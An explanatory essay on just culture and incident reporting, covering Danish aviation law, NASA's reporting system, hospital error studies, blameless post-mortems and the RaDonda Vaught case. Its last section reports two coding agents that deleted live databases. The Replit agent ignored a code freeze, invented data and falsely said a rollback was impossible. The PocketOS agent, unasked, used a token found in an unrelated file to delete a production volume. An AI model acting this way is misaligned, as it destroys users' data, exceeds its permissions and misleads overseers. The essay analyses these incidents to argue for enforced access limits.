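In 2000 a television journalist asked the chair of the Danish controllers' association why Denmark had far fewer reports than Sweden, which had about as much civilian air traffic. She answered that controllers feared retribution and disclosure, and that flight safety was suffering as a result. A parliamentary committee asked the association to explain, and in May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a new law. Naviair, the company that employs all of Denmark's controllers, gives this account in an appendix to *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety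 Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation agency.

Disclosure alone could discourage people from reporting. Christensen (2007), a director of the Danish aviation authority, recalls in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that freedom-of-information rules forced the authority to reveal the contents of its reports in 1997. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

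Something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon, incident reports from controllers then fell by 50%.

### Compulsory, confidential and free of punishment

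The Danish law made reporting compulsory, and anyone who fails to report an incident can be fined. In return, people who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and from discipline by their employer. Naviair says that no other Danish law guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable offence. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

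Many incidents involve both a pilot and a controller, and both must report them. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if they have reported it too. Before 2001, a controller who kept quiet might escape punishment. The new law made keeping quiet riskier than reporting, because the pilot in such incidents also had to report.

Reports are confidential rather than anonymous. Investigators know who wrote each one, so they can ask that person questions and share their findings, but revealing the person's identity outside the agency is an offence. The press cannot obtain the reports. Parliament accepted that the public had a right to know how safe Danish aviation was, so it required the authority to publish statistics that identified no one.

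### From 15 reports to 980

The system started on 15 August 2001, and Naviair received 20 reports from controllers in the first 24 hours. It received 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

Naviair warns against comparing these two figures, because the law also required controllers to report many kinds of incident that they could previously choose not to report. Reports of losses of separation are a fairer comparison, since they were mandatory both before and after the law. They rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 two years later.

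The authority's own figures also show a rise. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, records 3,617 reports from all of Danish aviation in 2002. About 24% of them (roughly 870) concerned air traffic control. Reports of flight incidents, which mostly came from pilots, rose by more than 75%.

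Naviair assesses every report to see whether something needs immediate correction, and it investigates every loss of separation thoroughly. An investigator collects the radar and voice recordings and interviews the controllers. Within ten weeks, the investigator must write a report recommending changes to prevent similar incidents. Naviair's investigators still work as controllers, which helps their colleagues trust them. When the reports showed that many hazards arose from misunderstandings between controllers and pilots, Naviair set up a forum with the safety officers of the main Danish airlines.

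The aviation authority looked for patterns in the reports. It found many cases in which an aircraft might have entered a runway without permission, and ran a campaign about them in autumn 2002. Further analysis showed that the problem mainly affected leisure flying and was concentrated at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen lists 23 such incursions in private flying in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The fall after 2003 is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the figures count only reported incursions.

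### More reports, fewer accidents?

The number of reports depends on two things:

*reports = incidents × share of incidents that people report*

The tripling of reported losses of separation after 2001 does not show whether flying became safer or more dangerous. If the number of incidents did not change, the share that controllers reported must have tripled, so they had previously reported a third at most. But reports would also rise from 15 to 45 if incidents fell from 100 to 60 and the share reported rose from 15% to 75%, or if incidents rose from 100 to 150 and the share reported doubled to 30%.

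The sudden change in August 2001 is strong evidence that controllers became more willing to report, because flying is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous just when the law took effect. It does not show that accidents became rarer. Naviair says the same of its own figures, noting that prevented accidents never appear in statistics. When the authority published its first figures, most of the media were mainly interested in how unsafe Danish aviation appeared to be.

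Judging the law by counting accidents instead would take decades in a small country. Suppose Denmark averaged one fatal airline accident every 20 years. The chance of five years without one would be about 78%. If the new system halved the risk, that chance would rise only to about 88%, so five years without a fatal accident would be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked.

### NASA as a go-between

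The United States chose a different way to protect people who report mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021) says the FAA decided that people would report more freely if another organisation received the reports. That August, the FAA agreed that the space agency NASA, which does not regulate pilots, would receive them.

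Each form includes a strip with the reporter's name. NASA's staff can use it to contact the reporter with questions, and then they stamp it with the date and send it back without keeping a copy. They also remove anything in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for reporters' identities, and NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

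The strip becomes useful if the FAA learns of the incident another way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove they sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. AOPA's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, advice from an American pilots' association, cites a 1982 court ruling that reckless conduct does not count as inadvertent.

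| | Denmark | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who receives the report | The aviation authority | NASA |
| What keeps the reporter's name secret | Disclosure is an offence | NASA returns the name and keeps no copy |
| Deadline for protection | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Protection | No prosecution or discipline | No fine or licence suspension, though the FAA may record a violation |
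| Exclusions | Accidents, sabotage, gross negligence, substance abuse | Accidents, crimes, deliberate or reckless violations, lack of competence, a violation in the previous five years |

The American system requires less trust from reporters because the regulator never learns their names. But incidents are easier to investigate under the Danish system, since the investigator can go back to the reporter weeks later. NASA can't do that once it has returned the strip that identifies the reporter.

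Neither country protects everyone. EUROCONTROL considers a complete "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable, because employees would not find a blanket amnesty credible. Both countries also exclude accidents from protection, and NASA passes accident reports to the authorities without removing the names. Naviair expects the real test of its system to come if people die in an air disaster in Denmark.

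### Hospital units that seemed to make more mistakes

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer mistakes with drugs. She found the opposite, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper.

Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient-days, depending on the unit. She also sent a survey about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

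Units that rated their nurse manager more highly had more detected errors. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both put the units in the same order. Edmondson suspected that staff in the better-led units were more willing to talk about their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, observed all eight units and ranked them by openness. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the stricter units as saying, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

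The best evidence for Edmondson's explanation comes from separating the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that the investigators also found in the charts. If the better-led units had made more mistakes, one would expect the second correlation to be stronger.

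With only eight units, though, one unusual unit could change these correlations considerably. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from those that were detected. Her study therefore supports the claim that good leadership makes people more willing to report errors, but it cannot show whether good leadership makes them safer.

A software team that reports no incidents may be careful, or it may be afraid to report them. A manager who pays bonuses for a low count gives both kinds of team a reason to report less.

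### Etsy and Google adopt the idea

In a 2012 essay (reposted on his site, Kitchen Soap, in 2013), John Allspaw, an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, described how the company reviewed its outages. Drawing on accident researchers in other industries, he argued that engineers who expect a reprimand leave out the details that would explain the failure. Etsy therefore let engineers give a full account of their part in an accident without fear of punishment.

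The practice spread quickly, and InfoQ's *Blameless Post-Mortems* (2014) compared how Etsy, GitHub and the software company Chef did it. *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that Etsy's staff also began to email colleagues about their own mistakes so that others would not repeat them. Allspaw's essay had little practical advice, but Etsy (2016) published a guide for the people who lead the reviews.

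Google described its method in its 2016 book on running large systems. Teams decide in advance which events require a written review, usually including any loss of data. This prevents a manager from deciding after an embarrassing incident that it was too minor to examine. Experienced engineers then check the draft review, and the team tracks the repairs like any other work.

Immunity under Danish law ends when there is an accident, but these companies' blameless post-mortems often deal with outages that have already harmed customers.

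### A blameless post-mortem, step by step

Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes a meeting in which staff go over an incident, build a timeline together, work out what they can learn and recommend changes. Suppose an operator runs a script to clear old test orders from staging, but it deletes customers' orders from production instead.

The group first assembles a timeline from logs, chat messages and people's memories. The operator started the script at 10:02, the first customer complained at 10:31, and staff began a restore at 10:50. Nobody discusses causes yet, but the timeline shows that no alarm went off for 29 minutes.

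Next, each person explains what they knew at the time. Allspaw asks what they did, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and in what order they thought things were happening. The operator says she expected the script to use staging because it had done so the week before. A colleague says he had since changed the default to production and assumed nobody else used the script. If someone had asked the operator "Why didn't you check?", she would probably have apologized, and nobody would have mentioned the default. The person leading the meeting also has to guard against hindsight.

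The group then lists the contributing causes. The default changed without notice, the script didn't show which database it was about to clear, the operator's credential could delete production data from a staging task, and no alarm went off when thousands of orders disappeared. For each cause, the group can ask whether removing it would have prevented or reduced the loss.

Finally, the group agrees on actions, each with an owner and a deadline. One engineer might remove the production permission by Friday, and another might add an alarm by the end of the month. "Be more careful with scripts" doesn't belong on the list, because nobody can check whether it has happened. The written review usually refers to people by role, and GitLab decided after its 2017 outage to redact engineers' names in future.

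### Do the reviews prevent repeat incidents?

Kitchen Soap gives reasons to expect that blameless reviews reduce incidents, but no count of incidents at Etsy before and after it adopted them. The Danish and hospital figures concern only willingness to report. Reviewers must then find the right causes, and somebody must carry out the repairs. Fifteen years after Edmondson's study, Chang and Mark (2011) still wrote in *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* that researchers knew little about how a climate of learning helps reduce errors.

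A company can rarely tell from its records alone whether blameless reviews reduce repeat incidents. Suppose it averages eight repeat incidents a year, and the reviews would prevent a quarter of them, leaving six. Even with no improvement, it would have six or fewer in about 31% of years by chance. The reviews may also encourage staff to record incidents they would once have ignored, making the results look worse.

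A better study would compare many teams that adopted the reviews at different times, and count only failures that can be detected without staff reports, such as outages that customers can see. It would also record how many of the agreed repairs each team finished, because even excellent reviews give a company no reason to expect fewer accidents if it never makes the repairs, such as removing a dangerous permission.

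### Who is accountable?

Some managers worry that blameless reviews protect people who do poor work. Allspaw replies that engineers are still "on the hook", because they have to explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". This approach works well for a capable engineer who made a slip, but an engineer could honestly explain one mistake after another and still be bad at the job.

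A company can judge ability from everyday work, without using the review. Similarly, the FAA never uses what a pilot told NASA about an inadvertent violation, but it still acts on what it learns from other sources. It also withholds the penalty waiver from pilots with a violation in the previous five years, which stops people from relying on it repeatedly but gives those pilots less reason to report.

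Managers should be cautious about inferring a pattern from a few incidents. If 20 equally careful engineers each make one mistake a year on average, there is about a 32% chance that at least one of them will make four or more in a year. That person will look careless, but may only have been unlucky or had the riskiest work.

Allspaw's argument has a weakness on deliberate risks. He says people act as they do because it makes sense to them at the time, and one of his examples is a person who believes the likely result is well worth the risk. A reckless person may believe the same thing. A review can establish what someone believed, but the company still needs a rule about which risks are unacceptable. The same question was at issue in the RaDonda Vaught case.

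The objection is stronger when applied to managers. If a review concludes that "the process" failed, the people who designed the process or refused to pay for a better one may never have to answer for it. Allspaw wants managers to understand how their staff really work, but his essay does not say what should happen to managers who ignore the recommendations.

Assigning some of the actions to managers is a partial remedy. In the invented example, the engineer who removes the permission may need two weeks away from other work, which only a manager can grant. If the review names the manager as responsible for that decision and the deadline passes, everyone who reads the review can see who left the permission in place.

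## RaDonda Vaught: a nurse convicted for a medication error

In Denmark, immunity for people who report their own mistakes ends when there is an accident. In March 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, over a fatal accident that she had admitted the same afternoon. She had injected a patient with a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The principle is harder to apply here than to a deleted database, because the patient died and Vaught had passed over many warnings before the injection.

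### From the order to the injection

The fullest account of the error is CMS's *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan* (2018), which combines an inspection report by the federal agency that runs Medicare with the fixes the hospital promised. Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was improving, and doctors sent her for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. The scanning staff asked for a nurse from the neurological intensive care unit because their own nurses could not monitor her, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*.

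Vaught was that day's "help-all" nurse, who assists colleagues as needed, and she had a trainee with her. A pharmacist approved the order at 2:49 pm. Vaught could not find Versed under Murphey's name in a computerised drug cabinet, because the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names and Versed's is midazolam. She then used the override, which releases drugs that no pharmacist has approved for the patient. While talking to the trainee about their next job, she typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which stops a patient's breathing but leaves them conscious.

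The cabinet recorded the withdrawal at 2:59. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name. She told Murphey that the drug would help her relax, injected it and left for the emergency department. At 3:29 staff called for a resuscitation team. They restarted Murphey's heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen, and she died shortly after 1:00 the next morning.

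Another nurse found the vial and asked Vaught whether it was what she had given. Vaught went straight to the doctors, who were still trying to work out what had happened, and told them it was her mistake.

### The prosecution's list

Prosecutors said Vaught had many chances to stop, and that she overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups at the cabinet (Michigan Public, 2022). Versed is a liquid, but vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed with liquid, and prosecutors said she mixed it without wondering why. They also said she had to look directly at a cap that read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" to fill the syringe.

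Counts of Vaught's mistakes vary with what people include. WBBJ's *Records* reports that a court filing listed at least ten, including being distracted by an unrelated conversation. After the verdict, the district attorney listed 18 acts of gross neglect, according to Berxi's *Medication Errors Lead to a Criminal Conviction*. One was failing to scan the drug and the patient's wristband, although the imaging area had no scanner.

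Long lists like these exaggerate the number of separate chances she had to catch the error. If a nurse had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of five warnings, she would miss all five only about 3% of the time. But a nurse who believes she has the right drug, and who clicks past similar screens every day, is likely to miss the fifth warning for the same reason she missed the first.

The powder and the cap are stronger evidence because they did not depend on the cabinet. Her leaving Murphey after the injection is also stronger evidence. The neglect charge concerned her failure to monitor Murphey, which would have been risky even with the correct drug, since midazolam can also depress breathing.

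The state's expert witness, a nurse and legal consultant, testified that Vaught had violated the standard of care. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that the prosecutor called her worse than a drunken driver, because it was as if she had driven with her eyes closed.

### The defence's evidence

Prosecutors based the most serious charge, reckless homicide, on the override, which was the weakest part of their case. Vaught had told the state nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day and could not get a bag of fluids without one. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days. A new records system was causing delays at the cabinets, and Vaught said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around them.

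Other witnesses supported much of this. A nurse educator from Vaught's unit testified that overrides were common at the time, according to CBS News' *Former Tennessee nurse RaDonda Vaught found guilty in woman's death* (2022). A former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution said all the hospital's nurses were experiencing delays and could use overrides to avoid them. But the hospital's medication safety officer said staff had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. Both accounts could be true, since nurses may keep using a shortcut after they no longer need it.

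In software terms, the override was break-glass access, meant for emergencies, that had come into everyday use. The cabinet displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders, but people soon stop taking a warning seriously when they have to ignore it to do their ordinary work.

In ECRI's *Criminalization of human error and a guilty verdict*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, listed further weaknesses at the hospital. The cabinet showed a paralysing drug after the user typed only two letters, and could not search brand and generic names together. The hospital stored the paralysing drug outside a sealed box, and doctors could still order the sedative as "Versed", a brand discontinued in 2003. If the cabinet had been designed differently, typing "VE" would have found the sedative.

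The defence also questioned the cause of death. A Vanderbilt neurologist said the brain injury alone might conceivably have killed Murphey. The medical examiner blamed vecuronium but could not verify how much Murphey had received, and said a small dose might not have been lethal.

None of this explains why Vaught did not read the name on the vial. She told the nursing board she had been "complacent" and "distracted", and she never denied the error.

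### What the hospital disclosed and changed

Vanderbilt fired Vaught on 3 January 2018. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. A hospital official later told the CMS inspectors that staff had been open with the family early on about a drug error. But the county medical examiner's office heard that Murphey had died of natural causes. According to WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say*, a Vanderbilt doctor told that office that any medication error was only hearsay. The hospital's settlement with the family barred them from discussing the death in public.

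Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip. In November 2018 CMS found that the hospital had not thoroughly analysed the event or all its causes. An official told the inspectors that staff had checked whether the cabinet was faulty, but that in the end "there were so many things the nurse did". This focus on the nurse is the person approach Reason described, and it probably helps explain why some of the most useful fixes came so late.

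The hospital took vecuronium off the override list on 1 March 2018, about two months after the death. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because a delay in an emergency could also kill somebody. Most of the other changes followed the inspection. From 27 November, nurses using an override to get any paralysing drug had to type "PARA", and each drug's name began with "Paralyzing Agent". The hospital added a warning that the patient must be ventilated, and began auditing whether a second person had independently checked these drugs. It also wrote rules for monitoring patients after medication, which its policies had lacked. Bar-code scanning in radiology was still pending.

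The change to the search was the most valuable, because a nurse looking for a sedative is unlikely to type "PARA" by accident. Like Chapanis's separated cockpit switches, it works even when the person is distracted.

The hospital faced few formal consequences. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS accepts Vanderbilt's plan to correct Medicare deficiencies* reports that CMS threatened to end Vanderbilt's Medicare contract, then accepted its correction plan eight days later. A state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried a "heavy burden of responsibility", according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. The department did not discipline the hospital, and the investigator's criminal investigation had looked only at Vaught's error.

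### Human error, at-risk behaviour or recklessness

Many American hospitals decide how to respond to a mistake using a scheme from David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into medicine. The scheme sorts conduct into three classes.

- Human error is doing something other than what one meant to do. The employer should console the person and look for ways to improve the system.
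- At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk when the person does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified. The employer should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
- Recklessness is a conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The employer may punish it.

Under the scheme, nurses who make the same choice should receive the same treatment, whether the patient dies or is unharmed.

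Vaught's choice of vecuronium was a human error, because she meant to take Versed. Her override was at-risk behaviour that her colleagues shared. Her failure to read the label is harder to classify. It was a human error if she normally checked names and missed this one while distracted, but at-risk behaviour if she had stopped checking because nothing ever went wrong. She told the nursing board she was both "distracted", which fits human error, and "complacent", which fits at-risk behaviour.

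Her lawyer argued that she could not have recklessly disregarded warnings if she sincerely believed she had the right drug. But this argument could also excuse someone who deliberately avoids looking. A person who dismisses every warning unread may well know that she is taking a risk, even though she does not know about the particular danger. Under Marx's classes, Vaught's conduct could be reckless or not, depending on what was in her mind.

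Tennessee law defines recklessness much as Marx does, and the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide. It convicted her of gross neglect and of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence. Criminal negligence does not require awareness of the risk, only that the person ought to have perceived a substantial and unjustifiable risk and that failing to perceive it was a gross departure from ordinary care. The law therefore punished conduct that an employer using Marx's scheme would probably have handled with coaching.

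### Would a colleague have done the same?

Reason's substitution test, which he adapted from the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston, is to consider whether a colleague with similar training and experience would have behaved differently in the person's place, given how events looked at the time. The test doesn't depend on what the person was thinking. If the colleague would probably have done the same, blaming the individual achieves little. Reason also suggested asking such colleagues whether they could be sure they would never have made the same kind of error.

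| What Vaught did | Marx's class | Would a comparable nurse have done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Used the override for a non-urgent drug | At-risk behaviour | Very probably |
| Took vecuronium after typing "VE" | Human error | Some would |
| Passed over the warnings and the name on the vial | Human error or at-risk behaviour; recklessness, according to prosecutors | Disputed |
| Left without monitoring the patient | At-risk behaviour | Unclear, since hospital policy gave little guidance |

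The two versions of the test can give opposite answers. Suppose that 95% of comparable nurses would have used the override, 5% would then have taken the wrong drug, 5% of those would have missed every warning, and half of those would have left the patient alone. The chance of the whole sequence is

*0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12%*

On these invented figures, Vaught fails the first version because a colleague sent on the same errand would almost certainly have acted differently. She passes the second because 10,000 such errands would produce about 12 deaths or near-deaths, and no nurse could honestly be sure of never causing one.

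The test also passes everyone in a unit that has stopped reading labels, even though the practice is dangerous. In that case, passing would be a reason to examine the managers who let the practice develop. Marx's classes handle this better because they treat a common shortcut as something to correct.

Neither method makes a strong case for prison. They differ over whether Vaught deserved discipline, and reasonable people could apply either one and disagree.

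### Who draws the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks that who decides whether an act is culpable matters more than how culpability is defined. In his book *Just Culture*, he argues that an act is neither culpable nor innocent until somebody judges it, and that the judgment depends heavily on who has the authority to make it.

Vaught's case supports him. The hospital fired her. The state health department first closed her case without action, then reopened it, and the nursing board revoked her licence in July 2021. Prosecutors argued that she had been reckless, but the jury found her criminally negligent. All of these decisions concerned the same actions on 26 December 2017. The hospital also had an obvious interest in a finding that blamed one nurse, and for months it controlled what outsiders knew.

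Janie Harvey Garner, who founded a large online nursing group, told CBS News that a jury of Vaught's peers would have consisted of intensive-care nurses. Those nurses would have known how often people override a medication cabinet. But they might have been too lenient about a mistake they feared making themselves, and patients have good reason to want outsiders involved.

Dekker's question shows that a careful definition offers little protection if whoever applies it has a stake in the outcome. A test is still necessary, because even an independent panel of experts and patients would have to decide by some standard.

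### What the family was owed

The best argument for holding Vaught individually responsible starts with the fact that Murphey could not check the drug herself and relied on a nurse who told her it would help her relax. According to a nursing manual that CMS quotes, the nurse is "ultimately accountable for the drug administered". Better cabinets protect future patients but do not address the family's claim that somebody wronged Murphey. If investigators attribute every death to systems, families may reasonably conclude that nobody has to take responsibility.

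However, families don't all want the same thing. At the sentencing in May 2022, relatives said Murphey would not have wanted Vaught to go to prison, but Murphey's husband wanted the maximum sentence, according to The Hospitalist (2022). Vaught apologised to the family for the first time that day. The prospect of prosecution may have discouraged her from apologising sooner, and the hospital's settlement kept the family from speaking publicly.

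Judge Jennifer Smith gave Vaught three years' probation, and the court would erase the conviction if she completed it, KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* reports. AORN's *No Jail Time for RaDonda Vaught* reports that prosecutors said they had achieved their aim of ensuring she never worked as a nurse again. But the nursing board had revoked her licence eight months before the trial.

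A family can be owed the truth, an apology, compensation and the removal of an unsafe practitioner without being owed a criminal conviction. The accountability argument also applies to everyone who contributed, so it is hard to see how it justifies convicting the nurse who admitted her mistake without penalizing the hospital that failed to report it.

### The law and reporting since the verdict

In 2024 Kentucky passed House Bill 159, which protects healthcare providers from criminal liability for harm that arises from their care, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. As in Denmark, someone still has to decide whether negligence was gross. The law should reassure nurses who make ordinary errors, though prosecutors rarely charged such errors before. It might not have helped Vaught, since a Tennessee jury in effect found her conduct grossly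 negligent.

The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would criminalise "the honest reporting of mistakes". Vaught told reporters that people would be wary of coming forward but should not be dishonest, according to WPLN's *Ex-Vanderbilt nurse found guilty of a lesser charge in patient death case*. Their worry has a basis, because prosecutors played the jury a recording of Vaught's admission to investigators. But silence might not have protected her, since another nurse had already found the vial and an anonymous tip brought in the authorities.

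Firm evidence that hospital staff reported fewer errors after March 2022 is hard to find. The predictions that they would came mostly from people who opposed the prosecution, though the fall in Dutch controllers' reports after a trial makes them plausible. Counting reports before and after the verdict would not isolate its effect, because hospitals were also losing staff and recovering from the pandemic. A better study would, like Edmondson's, compare the errors that staff report with those that investigators find in patients' charts. If reported errors fell while errors found in charts stayed level, nurses would probably have become more afraid to speak up.

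## Replit, 2025, and PocketOS, 2026: coding agents delete live databases

The warnings on Vanderbilt's drug cabinet did not stop RaDonda Vaught, because a nurse could dismiss them and still take the drug. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app on Replit, a service where people describe what they want and an agent writes and runs the code.

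According to a day-by-day account in Tom's Hardware, by Day 8 Lemkin had complained of overwritten code, invented data and changes he had not asked for, though he still liked the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas. On Day 9 he found that it had deleted the database during what he called a "code and action freeze". He had also told it to show him every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025).

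The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked, as he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page records "significant data loss", but Lemkin's post suggests that most of the loss was temporary, though it could have become permanent if he had believed the agent.

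### Why the freeze was not an enforced limit

A code freeze is a period when nobody at a software company may change the live system, such as the week before a launch. Companies can enforce one by switching off the tool that releases new code, or by withdrawing people's permission to write to the live system, but Lemkin's freeze consisted only of instructions in a chat.

An agent of this kind is built around a language model, which generates text from the conversation so far. That text may be a reply to the user or a command that the surrounding software runs. The freeze was part of the conversation, so it probably made a destructive command less likely, but everything else in the conversation also affects what the model generates, including error messages and the code it is working on. The database checks only whether the credential permits a command, and the freeze was not part of that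 check.

Instructions are still worth giving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance of running a destructive command in each task, and that a clear instruction reduces this to 0.01%. Over 10,000 tasks, the expected number of deletions falls from 100 to one. But the chance of at least one is still

*1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%*

An agent cannot delete production data with a credential that lacks write access to production, no matter how many tasks it does or what text the model generates.

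Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". That weekend the company began giving each app separate databases for development and production. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and was developing a planning-only mode that would let users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

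Separating development from production was the most useful of these changes, because an agent that ignores an instruction during development can then destroy only test data. It would also have saved the company in the 2017 Reddit story. It does much less for someone who asks an agent to work on production itself. The planning-only mode would be an enforced limit if Replit's software refused to run commands while it was on, but if the mode only told the model not to run them, the agent could ignore it as it ignored Lemkin's freeze.

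### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jer Crane, the founder, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

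The company was using the agent in Cursor, a code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway on a volume, which is a virtual disk. By Crane's account, the deletion went like this:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
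3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove the web addresses of its services.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which it identified by a string of letters and numbers.
5. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, with no request for confirmation.
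6. The backups stored with the volume disappeared too.

The call took nine seconds. As with Atlassian's deletion script, the request contained only an identifier, so nothing in it showed that the volume belonged to production.

An ordinary defence at any of the last four steps would have prevented the loss or kept it small. PocketOS was responsible for the first, keeping the token where the agent could not read it. Railway was mainly responsible for the next two, which were to prevent a token for web addresses from deleting volumes and to delay deletions so that they could be cancelled. Either company could have provided the fourth, an independent backup that would have survived the deletion.

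### Did narrower tokens exist?

Crane and Railway disagree most about the token. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, which made every token "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. He added that users had been asking for narrower tokens for years.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which lists four levels of access. The agent had found an account token, the broadest of the four, which gives access to everything in a user's account. A workspace token gives access to one workspace. A project token gives access to one project and can be narrowed to a single environment, such as staging. The fourth level is OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside app particular permissions.

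Earlier documents support Railway on this point. Railway's *Public API Reference*, as it stood in January 2026, said that a project token worked only for one environment in one project. Long before the accident, a user had asked in the Railway forum thread *API key with restricted scope* whether such a token would work with the API, and the answer was yes. Crane was therefore wrong to say that nobody could limit a token by environment. If PocketOS had stored only a staging token, the agent could not have used it to delete anything in production.

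He was right about operations, though. None of these documents describes a project token that can change web addresses but cannot delete a volume. PocketOS presumably wanted to manage the addresses its customers used, which belong to production, so the narrowest suitable token would have been one for the production environment. Nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token could not have deleted the volume there. That token would have protected PocketOS's other projects and environments, but possibly not the database that the agent deleted.

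The two men disagree less about why PocketOS had such a powerful token. Crane says the page for creating tokens gave no warning of what this one could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the page did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Three months before the accident, while announcing a new way to log in, Railway (2026) described users creating a token and hoping they "didn't mess up the permissions". The company had noticed this latent condition and begun to fix it for outside apps, but not for tokens that users created by hand.

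By August, Railway was advising users to "choose the narrowest token that does the job". This is good advice, but it is another instruction. The three tokens Railway listed still differed only in which places they could reach. Railway could also make the narrowest token the default and ask anyone who wants an account token to confirm they need one.

### A delay on the dashboard but not in the API

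If somebody at PocketOS had deleted the volume on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, they would have had 48 hours to cancel. Abdelwahab described the process in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. Railway checks that the person is an administrator and, if the account uses two-factor authentication, asks for the second proof of identity. It then emails the administrators and erases the volume after 48 hours unless somebody cancels.

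A request to the API faced only one of these obstacles, the check on the token. Abdelwahab explains that customers' scripts relied on the API to carry out commands at once, and that the agent had used a "legacy" part of it. The sample code in his earlier post has a similar gap, because it deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay or does not identify the user. It would be safer to delay every deletion unless the request asks for immediate deletion and comes with a special permission. The sample code also allows a later message to override the delay, so the protection depends on who can send that message.

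Railway changed the API within days, and volumes deleted through it now remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway announced the change in *Changelog #0288* (2026), writing that "one curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database" (curl is a common program for sending web requests). The 48-hour window would have saved PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion.

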